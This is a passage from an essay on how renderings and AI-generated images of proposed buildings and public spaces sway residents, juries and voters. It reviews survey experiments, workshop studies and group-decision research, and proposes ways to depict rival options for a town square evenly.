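In *How sociotropic aesthetic judgments drive opposition to dense housing development*, Broockman, Elmendorf and Kalla (2026) also concluded that such tastes are sincere. "Sociotropic" judgments are about what is good for a place in general, not just for the person judging. Most voters thought dense housing looked wrong in low-density neighbourhoods, including ones where they didn't live.

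The article *Can America build beautiful places again?* describes survey experiments with 5,999 Americans. People were far more willing to allow five-storey apartment buildings near others of similar size than near detached houses. They also rated the same photograph of an apartment building as less attractive if they read that the building would stand near a house. Support depended heavily on whether the architect had a reputation for excellent design or had received an "Aesthetic Atrocity Award". To check whether complaints about ugliness were really objections to new neighbours, the researchers asked some people about office buildings of the same size, and opposition was no weaker.

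On the Everybody Gets Pie podcast episode *Chris Elmendorf on Aesthetics, Developers & Housing Politics*, Elmendorf described a further check. The researchers showed people a picture of a proposed development that looked either pretty or ugly. Both homeowners and renters expected the ugly building to lower prices nearby. If people cared about appearance only because of its effect on prices, renters should have liked the ugly building more than homeowners did. Instead, the ugly picture reduced support by the same amount in both groups.

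Whether the ugly picture informed people depends on how much the proposal had settled about the building's appearance. If a developer has submitted a design with a grim façade, an accurate picture of it is good information. But when a city votes on allowing five-storey buildings along a main road, there is no façade to show yet, so whoever picks the picture decides whether the policy looks ugly. That choice may also affect what voters believe about rents and crime, since people in the experiment expected the ugly building to have bad effects on these too.

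Asking voters for their reasons may not reveal how much a picture mattered. One of the podcast's hosts, a council member in Falls Church, Virginia, recalled organising neighbours against a housing project about ten years earlier. The host disliked a rendering of the project ("a picture is what set me off"), then looked for other arguments against it and found several, including lost trees, affordability and the history of the site. A researcher who read those objections might have concluded that they, rather than the rendering, had prompted the host's opposition.

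It is less certain that better-looking buildings would help much in a real dispute. Noahpinion's *Will Americans want more housing if it looks prettier?* quotes Elmendorf's own caution that, apart from obvious rules such as not putting tall buildings among low ones, nobody has shown that a particular set of design standards would raise support much. Works in Progress' *Beauty In My Backyard* (2026) argues that ugliness matters little to people who live next to a development, because they also face the noise, the building works and the pressure on local services. Thousands of residents petitioned against I'On, a South Carolina neighbourhood that the essay considers one of the loveliest in North America. According to the essay, looks matter more to people who live elsewhere and only glance at the plan. If that's right, pictures of the town square would most influence voters from the other side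 of town, who would also be the least likely to notice a mistake in them.

### The wrong house on Gibson Street

Appearance is a good reason for a vote only if the picture shows what would actually be there. At a public meeting in Dorchester, a neighbourhood of Boston, in August 2026, the picture showed the wrong property. Daniel (2026), in *Ooops! Developer blames AI mapping for showing wrong house at abutter’s meeting*, reports that Tim Longden was presenting a plan to replace a vacant single-family house at 59 Gibson Street with a four-storey building of 14 apartments, but the slide showed number 63 next door, a three-storey building of a type Bostonians call a three-decker.

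Hiep Chu, an officer of the local civic association, told Longden, "I think you have the wrong home." Other neighbours and the official running the meeting agreed. Longden apologised and said, "I was using AI", adding that it "didn't map it the way I wanted it to". The official said she would arrange another meeting.

Only Longden's account connects the mistake to AI, and a person can paste the wrong photograph into a slide without using AI. The mistake could also have made the plan look more modest, since a four-storey building is a smaller change from a three-decker than from a single-family house. But it didn't win anyone over. Neighbours still called the project too big and objected to its lack of parking, and one asked how Longden could be sure which house would come down.

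The neighbours caught the mistake because they knew the street. They couldn't have done the same for the new building, which nobody had seen.

### Comparing renderings with finished places

Downes and Lange studied how pictures of unbuilt places go wrong by comparing 28 published visualisations with photographs of the finished projects. The 12 projects, in Sheffield and Dublin, included parks, a play area and university buildings. All had been completed since 2005 without major design changes after the visualisations were published. Downes and Lange took each photograph from as close as possible to the visualisation's viewpoint, then laid a transparent copy of it over the visualisation and lined up rooflines and footpaths. Finally, they outlined the buildings, plants, lights and street furniture in both images and compared them.

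| Part of the scene | What the pictures often showed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Street furniture | No railings, bins, signs, traffic lights or security cameras | Father Collins Park in Dublin without its bins or lighting |
| Transport | Little traffic, and sometimes no tram lines | No vehicles on the street beside a children's play area in Dublin |
| Plants | New trees in full leaf, with existing trees missing or bare where they would hide a building | Only a few reeds along a promenade that now has many |
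| Background | Buildings at the wrong angle or objects at the wrong size | Wind turbines in Father Collins Park at a very different scale from the real ones |
| Viewpoint | A raised camera, or a position where nobody would stand | A view of the same park from the water |
| Weather | Dry, usually sunny, and late spring or summer | A cloudless sky over the same park |

Most, but not all, of these differences make a place look tidier or more pleasant. For example, the artist left out reeds that soften the promenade's concrete edges, so the real park is better in this respect than the picture. Omissions can also have innocent explanations. Downes and Lange note that a picture with fewer objects takes less time to make, that designers often choose the plants after the artist has finished, and that planting is often the first thing cut when money runs short.

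The study was limited to whatever pictures were publicly available in two cities, and the researchers described the differences without counting how often each occurred. They took all their photographs in one week in August, so they could not show how much the leafy pictures differed from the same places in winter. They also did not ask whether any of the differences would have changed somebody's mind. A missing litter bin probably wouldn't, but a missing road beside a play area might well matter to a parent.

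### Accurate pictures and real reactions

A picture could have every bin and tram line in the right place and still fall short on response equivalence, because people might react differently to the real street. Once a project is finished, researchers can test this by showing some people the original pictures, taking others to the site, and comparing their reactions.

Wergles and Muhar (2009), in *The role of computer visualization in the communication of urban design*, studied a large square in Vienna that the city had remodelled. Half of the 76 participants visited the finished square, and the other half looked at a series of visualisations of the proposal. Everyone answered open-ended questions, and the researchers compared what the two groups noticed, felt and thought about the design.

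The pictures were poor at conveying textures, movement and other sensory qualities of the square. They communicated some parts of the design better than a visit did, because they directed attention to whatever was in the centre or the foreground. This is useful for explaining a design, but it is also a failure of response equivalence. If an artist puts a fountain in the middle of the picture, viewers will think about the fountain, while people crossing the real square may hardly look at it.

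The images in the Vienna study weren't highly realistic. Today's AI models would render stone and water better, but better textures would not stop the centre of a picture from attracting attention. The comparison was also small, and it couldn't separate the effects of the pictures from those of other conditions on the day of a visit, such as the weather or the number of people there.

Courts provide a cleaner test because jurors can check a picture against other evidence. In *Computer-Animated Displays and the Jury* (1997), the psychologists Saul Kassin and Meghan Dunn asked mock jurors to decide whether a man who had fallen to his death had slipped or jumped. Some heard only a spoken account of the fall, while others also saw a computer animation of it. The animation made jurors more likely to reach the right conclusion when it matched the physical evidence, and more likely to reach the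 wrong one when it showed one side's version and the physical evidence contradicted it.

So the same technique improved or damaged judgement depending on whether what it showed was right. However, this experiment concerned a past event, so there was a fact about what had happened. A proposed garden doesn't exist yet, so voters have no physical evidence to check a picture of it against. The closest substitutes are the written proposal, measurements of the site and forecasts of things like traffic, which don't determine most of what the picture shows.

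### How professionals make a place look inviting

Much of what they leave open is the lighting. In *Rendering Affective Atmospheres*, Mélix and Christmann (2022) collected 687 renderings of two very large developments, Hudson Yards in New York and Eko Atlantic in Lagos. They also interviewed four rendering artists, two of whom had worked on Hudson Yards.

One rendering of a promenade by the planned marina in Lagos shows mostly young people shopping or strolling. Warm yellow light from the ground floors of the buildings reflects off the water, and there are expensive boats in the background. In a rendering of Hudson Yards, the new glass towers reflect the sky and the older buildings around them, which makes the towers look as if they already belong there.

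One artist said that clients don't specify exactly how to light a scene or how warm to make it, so these choices are a matter of "individual freedom". The same artist said that on private developments, people tend to push a picture towards "the shiny, like, perfect aspect rather than to reality". Another artist thought that influence usually lay in "what's not shown", because clients don't want people talking about certain things. This is worrying for a public vote, because an artist whom no voter has heard of may choose the picture's mood, and a client with a stake in the result may choose what to leave out.

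There is also some pressure to make pictures realistic. The second artist said that they had become more so over the previous five to ten years, because developers didn't want buyers to turn up and feel let down. A disappointed buyer might refuse to buy in the developer's next building. Voters have less power to demand realism, because by the time a town finds that it dislikes its new garden, it has already given up the car park.

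Seeing many pictures of an unbuilt place can also make it seem familiar. An artist recalled making so many images of the mall at Hudson Yards that people would think, "that looks very familiar". Mélix and Christmann argue that such a series makes a project seem complete and feasible. At the time of their study, developers had built the first phase of Hudson Yards but only a small part of what the Eko Atlantic renderings showed.

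They didn't test the renderings on viewers, so their account of the pictures' power rests on their own analysis and the artists' stated aims. They found that the two projects used very similar pictures. They sorted the renderings, mainly by perspective and composition, into 19 types for New York and 18 for Lagos, and many of the types matched closely despite the differences between the cities.

### False content, selective content and unrelated mood

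A depiction can have three kinds of fault, and a rule that catches one may miss the others. *False content*, such as the wrong house in Dorchester, contradicts the proposal or the site. *Selective content* is true but leaves out something that would matter to the people deciding, such as the houses next to an out-of-scale tower. *Unrelated mood* is a feeling that comes from how the picture was made, not from the option, such as the warmth a golden sunset could add to any building.

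Accuracy rules work best against false content. A checker can compare an address, a height or a number of stalls with the written proposal, and the background with a photograph of the site. A picture without the tram's power lines would fail unless the proposal would remove them. But a checker can't test details that the proposal leaves undecided. If the council hasn't chosen the paving, nobody can call the shiny granite in the picture false, even if builders later have to roughen it because people would slip in the rain. Downes and Lange suggest showing materials only once the designers have agreed on them.

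A picture that leaves out relevant details can still pass an accuracy check, because everything it shows is correct. Detecting such omissions requires a rule about what the picture must include, such as the neighbouring buildings, the usual traffic and at least one view from eye level. No rule can list everything, so someone has to decide what matters, and experiments can help. Pietrzak and Mendelberg found that showing the street changed people's opinions of the same building, which is a good reason to require the street in every picture.

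Even a complete depiction may not be enough to inform people, because they don't pay equal attention to everything in it. Viewers of the Lausanne video, for example, recalled less about the lost parking.

Mood unrelated to the option is the hardest to catch with accuracy rules. Software can check that the shadows are right for seven o'clock on a June evening, but it can't determine why that time was chosen. A more useful test is whether the mood would fit a rival option equally well. The council could put the same evening light and smiling couple into a picture of the market or the car park without contradicting any facts, so these details give voters no reason to prefer one option over another.

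Some pleasant details in a picture would be accurate for only one of the options. The garden would have shade on a hot afternoon and the car park wouldn't, so a picture of people resting under the trees gives voters a real reason to like the garden, as long as the trees would be big enough by the time shown. If a council removed everything pleasant from its pictures, it would hide part of what the garden offers.

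## What happens when a group discusses the pictures

Most experiments on depictions measure people one at a time. Councils, competition juries and residents' panels talk before they decide, and talking could weaken a picture's influence. For example, someone who knows the town square might point out that the garden in the sunny picture leaves no room for delivery lorries. But talking could also strengthen it, because the picture is one of the few things that everyone in the group has seen.

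### What a group can put right

Groups catch some mistakes. In Leawood an architect explained the confusing renderings, and in Dorchester the neighbours recognised that the house was the wrong one. Both corrections depended on somebody in the room knowing the relevant fact and saying it.

People can also find fault with a picture without special knowledge. In the Japanese workshops that Kubota and colleagues studied, a child said that one of the aircraft in an AI picture of a future city would crash in about three seconds if it kept going.

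A group of adults at the same workshops suggested putting digital displays on bridges, guardrails and road surfaces. When the facilitator showed them a picture of all this together, one person complained that there was "almost nothing natural left" and another thought it looked like a place with a lot of crime. The group's final picture had fewer displays and more greenery. This is a good argument for using pictures in a discussion, because the group's ideas had sounded fine to its members until they saw them together.

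The problem in that case was visible in the picture. A group is less likely to notice something the picture leaves out, especially if only one member knows about it.

### Why groups talk about what everyone knows

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), students in groups of four chose between three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with eight strengths and four weaknesses, while the other two had four of each, and all three also had some neutral traits. In some groups, every member read everything. In others, the researchers split up the facts so that each member read about only two of A's strengths but all four of A's weaknesses, and about all four of B's strengths but only one of B's weaknesses. Across the group, the four students still had all the facts they needed to see that A was better.

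Psychologists call this arrangement a *hidden profile*, because no member alone can tell which option is best. The groups tended to choose whichever candidate had the most support before the discussion, rather than A. Memory tests suggested that the discussion had preserved members' distorted view of the candidates.

Stasser and Titus explain the result partly by chance, since a fact that everyone knows has more people who might mention it. In another of their examples, three people choose between two options, one with seven points in its favour and the other with four, all equally convincing. Suppose the first option is the market, the second is the garden, and the three people are a residents' panel that has seen the council's leaflet. The pictures clearly show all four of the garden's advantages, such as its shade and its lawns, but only one of the market's. The market's other six advantages,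 such as the rent that stalls would bring in, are split among the members, so that each knows two that the others don't. Every member therefore knows four points for the garden and three for the market, and arrives preferring the garden.

If each member has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any point they know, a point known to all three has a 66 per cent chance of coming up (1 − 0.7³), compared with 30 per cent for a point known to only one. On average, the panel will hear 2.6 points for the garden and 2.5 for the market, although there are seven points for the market and only four for the garden. Stasser and Titus add that people are more likely to bring up facts that support what they already prefer, which would help the garden further.

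Later research mostly supports this account. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were divided among members than when everyone had all of them. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* notes that groups also repeat shared arguments more often than unshared ones. Expert panels have the same difficulty. *Making better decisions in groups* gives the example of a grant panel whose members have different expertise but focus on what they all understand, such as an applicant's track record. A competition jury might likewise spend its time discussing the renderings and never hear its only engineer's opinion of the roof.

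Talking about the pictures may do little harm in itself, as long as people also say what only they know. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of the discussion on facts that everyone had, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how many unshared facts came up. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, likewise concluded that the main problem was that groups exchanged too little information overall, not that they favoured shared facts. They also found that groups sometimes missed the best option even when the discussion went well.

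These studies used descriptions that researchers had arranged to mislead, and they don't show how strongly a picture would steer a discussion. A picture might influence people more than a written fact because it stays in view while they talk, or less if they discount it as advertising.

### Eight groups at a science museum

Kubota and colleagues have looked most closely at AI pictures in group discussion. In September 2025 they ran two workshops at a science museum in Japan. The 31 participants, from primary-school children to people over 60, worked in eight groups of three to five. Their task was to imagine a future city that used digital signs.

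Each group chose a setting, such as a station or a park, and its members spent about five minutes writing down their own ideas. A facilitator then showed them an AI picture made in advance, which contained none of those ideas. As the group talked, the facilitator turned the conversation into a prompt, generated a new picture and showed it to them for the next round. Each session lasted about half an hour and had two to four rounds. Afterwards the researchers compared the transcripts with the prompts, pictures and notes.

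The groups discussed in detail what they could see, such as the width of pavements and the shape and position of screens. They gave less sustained attention to what the signs were for, what information they would carry, and how they would get power. Multilingual directions, help for tourists and relief of overcrowding each came up early in at least one group. Nobody rejected these ideas, but the groups said little more about them.

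In one group of five adults, three people began by talking about disasters. One said that parks, where people gather in an emergency, could display news of missing people and incoming supplies. Another suggested road displays that could switch to evacuation directions, and the third wanted people to be able to look up the information they needed. A fourth member proposed roads that changed colour to guide traffic.

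The facilitator asked in the prompt for information about missing people and relief supplies. The resulting picture mostly showed roads with signs built into them, and the disaster uses were barely visible. One member asked, "Is the park somewhere else?" The facilitator pointed to something that might have been the park but wasn't sure.

The conversation then moved to traffic lanes, separating pedestrians from vehicles, and automated driving. The person who had proposed the road signs became central to the discussion, while the person who had asked about the park made no further recorded contribution. When the group presented its ideas to the other participants, only the moderator mentioned disasters.

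More than half of this group had raised disasters, and nobody had argued against them. The picture seems to have settled what the group talked about next, as a vote or a chairperson normally would. The change wasn't complete, though. One of the people who had talked about disasters joined the discussion of roads, and Kubota and colleagues point out that the broader idea of signs that respond to circumstances survived as live traffic guidance.

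The participants liked the pictures. On a scale from −3 to 3, they gave an average of 2.3 to the statement that AI pictures had helped them share ideas and work together. They also rated the final pictures as closer to the future they had imagined (1.9) than the starting ones were (1.0). A convenor who relied on a satisfaction survey would have concluded that the workshops had gone very well and missed the absence of the disaster signs.

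The study had no comparison group that talked without pictures, so it can't show that the pictures caused these changes. Conversations drift anyway, and people with half an hour to produce a picture have good reason to talk about what goes in it. The facilitators also influenced the discussion by writing the prompts and choosing which pictures to show. The researcher who led the analysis had been a facilitator and had come away thinking the pictures might be narrowing the conversation. To guard against bias, the researcher looked for cases that didn't fit that impression, so the account includes examples such as the surviving idea of responsive signs. The groups were also inventing a city, with no rival options to choose between, so the findings are more relevant to design workshops than to ballots.

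### Do flawed pictures start better conversations?

An inaccurate picture can be useful in a design workshop. Guridi and colleagues interviewed nine young Californians from Latin American immigrant families about improving a park in Los Angeles. One researcher asked the questions while another typed the answers into an image generator, and the researchers and participants discussed the images as they appeared.

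One woman had been unable to name anything that would reflect her Mexican heritage until the model produced a picture of a park with a mural, which reminded her of her mother's stories about murals back home. Another described a park from memory, and the model jumbled its sports pitches. While correcting the picture, she explained where the playground, the basketball court and the trees had been and where she used to sit. People the team had interviewed a year earlier without pictures talked more about activities and less about where things were.

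An accurate picture could end the conversation. When a third woman saw a picture of a playground she remembered, she said, "It was exactly like this one", and her only correction was that the sand should be yellower. Guridi and colleagues call such pictures "Fake Perfects" and prefer "Conversational Imperfects", flawed pictures that get people talking.

However, this depended on an interviewer who knew what to ask next, and each interview had only one interviewee. An interviewee who spotted a mistake had the full attention of two researchers, whereas the person looking for the park in the disaster-signs group had to compete with four other people for attention.

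Thestesen and Wieczkiewicz, two students at Aalborg University in Denmark, made pictures vague on purpose. Their paper, *Facilitating Dialogue Through Generative AI in Urban Planning Workshops*, describes a tool called CAPE AI, which generates pictures from printed cards with themes such as "Local Business". Each person first thinks about a few cards alone, then tells the group which ones matter to them. The group shows up to five cards to a camera, and the program reads the words and produces a fairly abstract picture. This takes about 40 seconds, during which the group discusses what it expects to see.

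The students tested the tool with six fellow students and then with eight architects who played citizens. One architect wondered whether an image contained a petrol station. Another couldn't tell if a patch of plants was flowers or corn, and then suggested mixing edible plants with decorative ones. The architects thought the tool brought the group together, partly because holding up the cards was a shared job. But the tests included no real citizens and no comparison with cards alone, and architects are unusually good at getting ideas from a vague picture.

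None of this justifies putting mistakes in a leaflet before a vote. An interviewer can ask what is wrong with a picture of the garden and write down the answer, but a household that receives the picture in the post may just believe it.

### Getting stuck on the first picture

The interviewers in Los Angeles worried that the first picture of a session might limit everything that followed. Designers call this *design fixation*, which means sticking too closely to an example already seen.

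Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, tested whether AI pictures help people escape design fixation. They gave 60 people with some experience of visual design 20 minutes to sketch as many characters as they could for a chatbot. Everyone saw the same example character, which had 14 distinctive features. A third worked without help, a third could use Google's image search, and a third could use the image generator Midjourney. Raters who didn't know the purpose of the experiment counted how many of the 14 features appeared in each sketch.

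The AI made fixation worse. According to the researchers' statistical model, a typical sketch repeated about a quarter of the example's features when people worked without help and about a third when they used AI. The AI users' sketches were also less original, and there was weaker evidence that they drew fewer sketches and varied them less. Some of them moved away from the example but then fixated on the AI's pictures.

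Image search increased fixation nearly as much, so the effect isn't unique to AI. Looking at finished pictures of any kind may make it harder to think of something different. The experiment used a 2023 version of Midjourney, and participants worked alone. A group could do better, because one member who isn't stuck can suggest something new, or worse, because all its members have seen the same picture.

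In the invented town, fixation matters most before the ballot, while the council is still choosing the options. If officials open a public meeting with a picture of a garden, residents may spend the evening improving the garden and never propose a playground.

### What a facilitator or an AI could do

The easiest precaution is to let people talk before they see any pictures. Each member of a residents' panel could write down what they know about the square and what worries them, and then read it out. That would bring the stallholder's knowledge of rents and the shopkeeper's knowledge of deliveries into the discussion before the pictures could draw attention away from it. The hidden-profile experiments give good reason to expect this to help. CAPE AI's workshop follows roughly this order, and people in its first trial liked starting alone, but the trial didn't compare this order with showing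 the pictures first.

Writing ideas down beforehand may not be enough, since the Japanese groups did this and many of their ideas still faded. Going back to the notes seems to have helped one group. Rereading a worksheet prompted its members to think about emergency power for the signs, and they included the idea in their final presentation. A facilitator could build on this by keeping a list of everyone's concerns next to the picture, including those that no picture can show, such as the yearly cost of the garden. At the end, the group would go through the list and say which concerns it had dealt with, dropped or forgotten. The evidence for this is one success in one group, though, and no experiment has tested such a list.

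A facilitator can also announce what each new picture has added or lost. The group that reread its worksheet had at first wanted streets with many kinds of vehicles moving at different speeds, and an early picture showed them. A later picture had mostly ordinary cars, and the group didn't mention the variety when it presented its ideas. Someone comparing the two pictures could have noticed the loss. The facilitators sometimes explained such changes, for example by telling a group that the AI had added a drone on its own. That is useful when people might otherwise adopt an invented detail without noticing, though the Montréal residents adopted their wooden bench knowingly. In the disaster-signs group, a member pointed out that the park seemed to be missing, but the conversation moved on. The facilitator would probably have had to stop the discussion and ask whether the group still wanted the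 park.

Better software could prevent some of the losses. Kim, Khan and colleagues (2026) built AtoMix, a program in which people assemble a picture from separate pieces and can change one piece without regenerating the whole image. It also records where each piece came from. They compared it with an ordinary image generator in a study of 24 people, with two groups of six using each system. People who used the ordinary generator said that core ideas became "diluted over time". An AI model rated the ideas in each round as more distinct from one another with AtoMix (4.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.7). It also rated ideas as carrying over slightly better from round to round (3.7 compared with 3.4), but that difference could easily be chance. Participants worked in silence, so the study can't show whether the record of changes would help people in an argument.

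Kubota and colleagues suggest having an AI compare the discussion, the prompts and the successive pictures, and remind the group of concerns that had disappeared. They also suggest cards with questions to answer between pictures, such as who would maintain the technology. They tested neither idea. The disaster signs would have been easy for such a tool to flag, because they were in the prompt but barely visible in the picture. A concern that the facilitator had left out of the prompt would be harder to recover, since the AI would have to find it in the transcript.

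An AI that decides which concerns to bring back would have some of the picture's influence over the agenda. The council could limit this by having the AI list every concern in the words of the person who raised it and letting the group choose which to discuss. The list would be long and sometimes tedious, but members could see if something was missing.

Researchers could test these practices by adding pictures to a hidden-profile experiment. They would give each member of a panel a few facts about the square that nobody else had, and randomly assign panels to see a sunny garden or a cloudy one. Some panels would talk freely, some would talk before seeing the pictures, and some would see a list of concerns beside the pictures. Everyone would vote privately before and after the discussion. The votes would show whether discussion narrowed the gap between the sunny and cloudy panels, correcting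 the pictures' influence, or widened it, strengthening that influence.

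## How an AI could depict rival options evenly

If a residents' panel sees a proposed garden in sunshine and a proposed market under clouds, it has to correct for the difference to compare them fairly, and it may not succeed. It would be easier to show the panel evenly matched pictures from the start. AI is well suited to making them because it can redraw every option in the same light for a few cents and record each choice. Most of the steps have some research behind them, but nobody seems to have tested them together.

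### Facts first, then settings

The AI should first list what each proposal specifies and ask the council to correct the list. For the town square, the list might look like this, with invented sums of money.

| | Car park | Market | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | 80 spaces | Paving, with 30 stalls on Thursdays and Saturdays | Lawns, benches and 20 trees |
| Yearly income | £50,000 in parking charges | £45,000 in stall rents | None |
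| Yearly upkeep | £10,000 | £15,000 | £40,000 |
| Still undecided | When to resurface it | Whether cars may park there on the other five days | Species of tree, and where the lawns and benches go |

Hausladen and colleagues wrote a similar record, which they called a fact pack, for the chatbots in their Lausanne experiment. They told the factual chatbot to rely on it and to point out anything missing, and the answers rarely strayed from it. An image model can't point out a gap in the record because it has to draw something there, so a language model or a person has to check for gaps first.

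Some gaps in a proposal are too important for an illustrator to fill. Only the council can decide whether cars could park on the market's paving five days a week. If they could, the town would lose much less parking than voters might assume.

The AI then lists the remaining unspecified details. Some apply to every option, so the council can choose one value of each for all three pictures. These are the viewpoint, eye height, season, weather, time of day, years since completion and standard of upkeep. Others belong to a single option, such as the species of tree or the colour of the awnings.

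Research on what people like in renderings gives good reason to keep the shared settings the same for every option. In *Design Attributes Influencing the Success of Urban 3D Visualizations*, Llinares Millán, Iñarra Abad and Guixeres Provinciale (2018) asked 75 people, about half of them architects, to rate 27 computer images of urban designs. The more people liked an image's colours, plants, people and sky, the more cheerful and warm they found it. People without architectural training judged the image and the project in much the same way, and how functional the place looked made no clear difference to either judgement. The images differed in many ways at once, so the study can't show how much a blue sky adds by itself. But if voters find it hard to judge a plan separately from its picture, the council shouldn't give one option a better sky than the others.

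The council might set every picture in the leaflet at eleven o'clock on a Saturday in May, in dry but cloudy weather, five years after the work ends. The viewpoint could be the church door, at the eye height of a standing adult. The council should publish these settings before anyone sees a picture, because any later change, even to the weather, will look like an attempt to favour one option.

Upkeep is easy to forget. Llinares Millán and colleagues review earlier research that linked untidy vegetation to lower ratings. If the AI draws all three options in perfect condition, the garden gains most, because a lawn takes far more work to keep perfect than tarmac does. The council's gardeners could describe what a lawn looks like on a budget of £40,000 a year, and the AI could draw that.

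### The car park needs redrawing too

Photographing the car park would be easier for the council than rendering it, but voters would then be comparing a photograph with two renderings. Llinares Millán and colleagues cite one study in which people judged the beauty of the same landscape very differently depending on how realistic the picture was. In another, photographs of a landscape did better than computer renderings of it.

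It would be better to build the car park in the same 3D model as the market and the garden, then have the same image model finish all three. The number of cars should come from the ticket machines' records. Llinares Millán and colleagues also cite research linking cars and overhead cables to lower ratings, so a full car park will probably look worse than a half-empty one.

The council could still print a small photograph of the car park beside the redrawn version as a check. If the redrawn tarmac looks cleaner than the real tarmac, voters will know to expect the garden to look worse than its picture too.

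### People in the picture

Planners have complained for years about the crowds in renderings. In Halbur and Haugh's *False Friendliness* (2010), Brent Toderian, then Vancouver's planning director, called these crowds "wishful thinking" and compared them to a hamburger that looks better in the advertisement. He judged a rendering by whether the design included anything likely to draw that many people.

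The council could apply this test by counting people at a similar market. Suppose someone visits one in the next town at eleven o'clock every day for a week and finds 120 people on Saturday, 35 on Thursday and 8 on each of the other days. The average is 28, but a picture with 28 people wouldn't match any day of the week. The AI should draw as many people as were counted on the day shown and give that number in the caption.

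Leaving people out isn't a good alternative, because Tomasz Biernacki, a rendering artist whom Halbur and Haugh quote, thinks they are necessary to show scale. But Biernacki also warns that viewers look first at people's eyes for signs of emotion, which draws attention away from the architecture. Biernacki therefore uses figures who are blurred or have their backs turned. An AI could do the same for every option, so that no option looks better because the people in it are smiling.

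### Costs and losses

A fair set of pictures also has to show what the town would give up. If a traffic forecast predicts cars circling the next street on Saturdays, the AI should draw that street, with the forecast number of cars, for each option that removes parking. The council also shouldn't leave out the car park's drawbacks, such as August heat and a lack of seating, just because everyone is used to them.

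An AI may need to show a loss in a separate picture. In the Lausanne experiment, nearly two-thirds of participants' recollections about parking also mentioned the greenery that replaced it. Likewise, a picture of the garden without cars mainly shows the benefit.

Voters will also ask about money. One participant in the Lausanne experiment asked the factual chatbot, "Will taxes be increased to pay for this?" The council should print the record of agreed facts beside the pictures, with the same rows in the same order for each option. The research on rainwater landscapes also supports giving voters both pictures and text.

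### Drawing lots

The shared settings leave some details open, such as whether the garden has lime or cherry trees and whether its benches stand in rows or in a circle. The AI can list the reasonable possibilities for these details and make several faithful depictions of each option. The ones printed in the leaflet are then chosen at random, so that nobody can pick the prettiest of, say, two hundred.

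Somebody still has to reject pictures that contain mistakes, such as a market with thirty-four stalls, and a checker who prefers the market could dismiss an attractive garden as "unrealistic". The council should therefore allow a picture to be rejected only if it contradicts the record or the settings, and should publish the rejected pictures with the reasons.

A random draw can also skew the result by chance. Suppose the garden would get 40 per cent of the vote with half of the possible pictures and 30 per cent with the other half. If every household gets the same picture, the result will be five points above or below the average of 35. If the council instead draws twenty pictures at random and sends them to randomly chosen households, the typical error falls to about 1.1 points (5 ÷ √20).

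Neighbours would then find different gardens in their leaflets, and some would suspect a trick. The council would have to explain why on the front page and put all the versions online. A small town might prefer one leaflet for everybody and accept the risk.

### Where matching fails

*Matched depictions* show rival options with the same viewpoint, light, level of detail and other settings. Matching prevents a lot of tilt, but it can't help with anything the pictures don't show. For example, the garden's soil would soak up rain that now runs off the tarmac into the drains, but three pictures of a dry Saturday don't show this.

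Money is even harder to depict evenly. According to the record, the car park brings the council £40,000 a year after upkeep, while the garden would cost it £40,000 a year. Choosing the garden would therefore leave the council £80,000 a year worse off, or £10 for each of the town's 8,000 households. A voter who looked only at the garden's upkeep would think the cost was half that. Adjusting the lighting in the images can't correct this mistake, so the leaflet has to state the difference in words.

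Depicting the options in any single year also favours one of them. A year after completion, the market would look finished while the garden would be new turf and saplings. After twenty years, the trees might shade half the square and the paving would probably have patches. Five years, the compromise in the settings above, would leave out both how bare the garden starts and how full it becomes. It would be better to show every option at the same two dates. A tree specialist should supply the tree heights, because an image model draws whatever height looks natural.

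The market also needs a crowd to look like a market. If the council drew thirty people in every picture, the market would look like a failure, the garden would look popular, and the car park would look oddly crowded. The council can avoid this by applying the same rule to each option, which is to draw as many people as the counts support, and letting the number differ.

Even the choice of viewpoint can favor one option. From the church door, the front row of stalls would hide most of the market, while the lawns would be in plain view. From an upstairs window, all thirty stalls would be visible, but the crowns of the trees might cover the benches. One solution is to let the supporters of each option pick a viewpoint where people stand or sit, then draw all three options from all three places. With two dates and two kinds of day (market and non-market), that makes 36 pictures, which is far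 too many for a leaflet but easy to fit on a website.

### Three meanings of equal treatment

Many of these difficulties arise because "equal treatment" can mean giving each option the same settings, showing each at its best, or making each picture an equally accurate guide to what the town would get. For the town square, these approaches produce very different pictures.

| Meaning | Car park | Market | Garden |
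|---|---|---|---|
| Same settings (here, a cloudy Tuesday in March, one year on) | Rows of parked cars | Bare paving with a few people crossing it | Saplings and muddy new turf |
| Each at its best | A free space beside the shops on a wet evening before Christmas | A packed Saturday morning in September | Full-grown trees in June, twenty years on |
| Same accuracy | An ordinary weekday and a busy Saturday | A trading day and a non-trading day | Summer and winter, soon after planting and twenty years on |

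Using the same settings for every option is the easiest approach to check. If the council showed the car park, the market and the garden on a Tuesday in March, it could honestly describe the pictures as matched, but they would favour the car park. A Saturday would fill the market, and a date twenty years later would fill the garden. If the council knew the effect of each date when it chose, it would still be picking a favourite.

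Showing each option at its best works well in a design competition, where jurors expect entrants to flatter their own work and can allow for the flattery. It is less useful to voters because it hides how often, or how soon, the best moments would come. The market would be packed only one morning a week. The garden would take twenty years to look as it does in the June evening scene, and some of the people voting for it wouldn't live to see that.

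Equal accuracy is closest to what voters need, since they will live with the result on ordinary days as well as good ones, but it is also the hardest to achieve. The car park already exists, so the AI can draw it almost perfectly, while the garden depends on the weather, the trees and the council's future budgets. It is fair to show a wider range of outcomes for the garden, with four pictures to the car park's two. Supporters of the car park may object, although the council could give each option the same total space on the page. Nobody will be able to check fully whether the pictures were equally accurate, because the town will build at most one of the proposals.

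For an official leaflet, the council should aim for equal accuracy and use shared settings wherever they help achieve it. When the two conflict, as they do over crowd size, the council should drop the shared setting and explain why in the caption. It can then use numerical tests to check whether the finished images still favour an option.

### Convenors and advocates

A convenor owes voters this kind of evenness, so an AI making pictures for the council should aim for it even if the official who writes the request doesn't ask. As advocates, the garden's supporters owe voters less and are free to argue for the garden, so an AI can reasonably draw it for them in June with full-grown trees. But it should refuse to draw forty trees, to put full-grown ones in a picture captioned "next summer", or to make a campaign leaflet look like the council's.

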